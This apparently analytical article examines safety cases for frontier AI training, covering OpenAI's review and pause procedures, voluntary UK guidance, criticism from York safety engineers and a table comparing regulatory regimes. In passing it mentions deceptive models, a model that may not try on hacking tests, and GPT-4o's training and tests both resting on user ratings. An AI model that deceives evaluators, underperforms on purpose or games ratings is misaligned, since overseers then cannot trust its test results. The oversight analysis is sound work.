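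Bu Shuqing describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases safety guidelines for AI training"), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation covers how the model is trained, isolated and monitored. A colleague who didn't write it then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case.

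That last requirement treats the safety case as a certificate that lapses when one of its stated assumptions turns out to be false. The dissent report is also sensible, because people who have spent months preparing a run have a motive to believe their own argument. But the reviewers Bu lists all work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an agency that doesn't share in its profits.

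OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it follows people's intentions. That decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad result, but one cancelled release doesn't establish how often it would do the same on weaker evidence.

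These rules remain voluntary. On October 12, the UK's AI Security Institute observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It offered to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements.

### Criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. All three authors work at York, and Ibrahim Habli helped develop AMLAS, so they have a stake in that method, but their criticism is specific enough to judge on its merits.

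Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier AI rely on the developer having tested the model before release and found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine also relies on decisions that engineers made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and it stays in use until the engine is retired. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to build safety cases this way, starting with the choice of architecture and training data.

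OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 supports them. The training and the test results both relied on users' ratings, and only an evaluator who examined both could have noticed this.

They also oppose splitting the argument into a separate case for each stage, such as one for the early training on large amounts of text, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. If a model learns dangerous facts from its training text, later training and filters can reduce the chance that it reveals them but may not remove the knowledge. OpenAI's September guidelines are open to this objection because, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out, they cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment. The reviews that OpenAI described in November cover more of the model's life, but a series of reviews isn't necessarily one connected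 argument.

Another complaint is that some arguments skip steps. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument to connect them. If a model fails every task in a hacking test, that supports the claim only if the tasks were easy enough for a dangerous model to pass some, the model was trying, and attackers won't have better tools than the testers did. By writing out these conditions, the developer can see what still needs checking and, after an update, which conditions may have changed.

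Safety cases have critics within AI research too. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing them can harm people's judgment and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues offer less guidance on how safe a system must be. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further reduction would take money and effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. That requires some estimate of the remaining risk, and nobody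 has a reliable one for events that have never happened. Their worked example, about deceptive models and dangerous weapons, takes its evidence from published research rather than from one real model, so it doesn't show that the full method would catch dangers that existing tests miss.

### Which claim each regime requires

| Regime | Kind of claim | Evidence it accepts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
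| FAA and EASA, fixed models | A fixed model, assessed again for each version | Tests, analysis and monitoring in service | Methods and a joint standard still in development |
| FAA, learning in service | The learning algorithm or the sequence of updates | No accepted method yet | Research, at a lower priority |
| FDA change control plan | A sequence of updates, limited to listed changes | Results of agreed tests for each version | In use |
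| EU AI Act, planned changes | A sequence of updates that keeps meeting the requirements | Technical documentation, often assessed by the provider, and monitoring | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AMLAS | A fixed component in a particular system | An argument supported by evidence from data, training and tests | Voluntary guidance |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | Every version that acts during a run, in its environment | A structured argument, a dissent report and internal review | Company policy, still developing |

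None of these regimes requires a mathematical proof, though one could be part of the evidence in all of them. The FAA lists formal methods among its research topics, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that such methods can work on large general-purpose networks.

For a small network, a certified region of weights could be one of the technical measures that the EU requires developers to document, because it limits every future update in advance. For a language model in training, it is more realistic to verify the software that isolates the model. That software can stay the same while the weights change, so a proof about it would hold for the whole run, provided that the proof described the computer and its network connections correctly.
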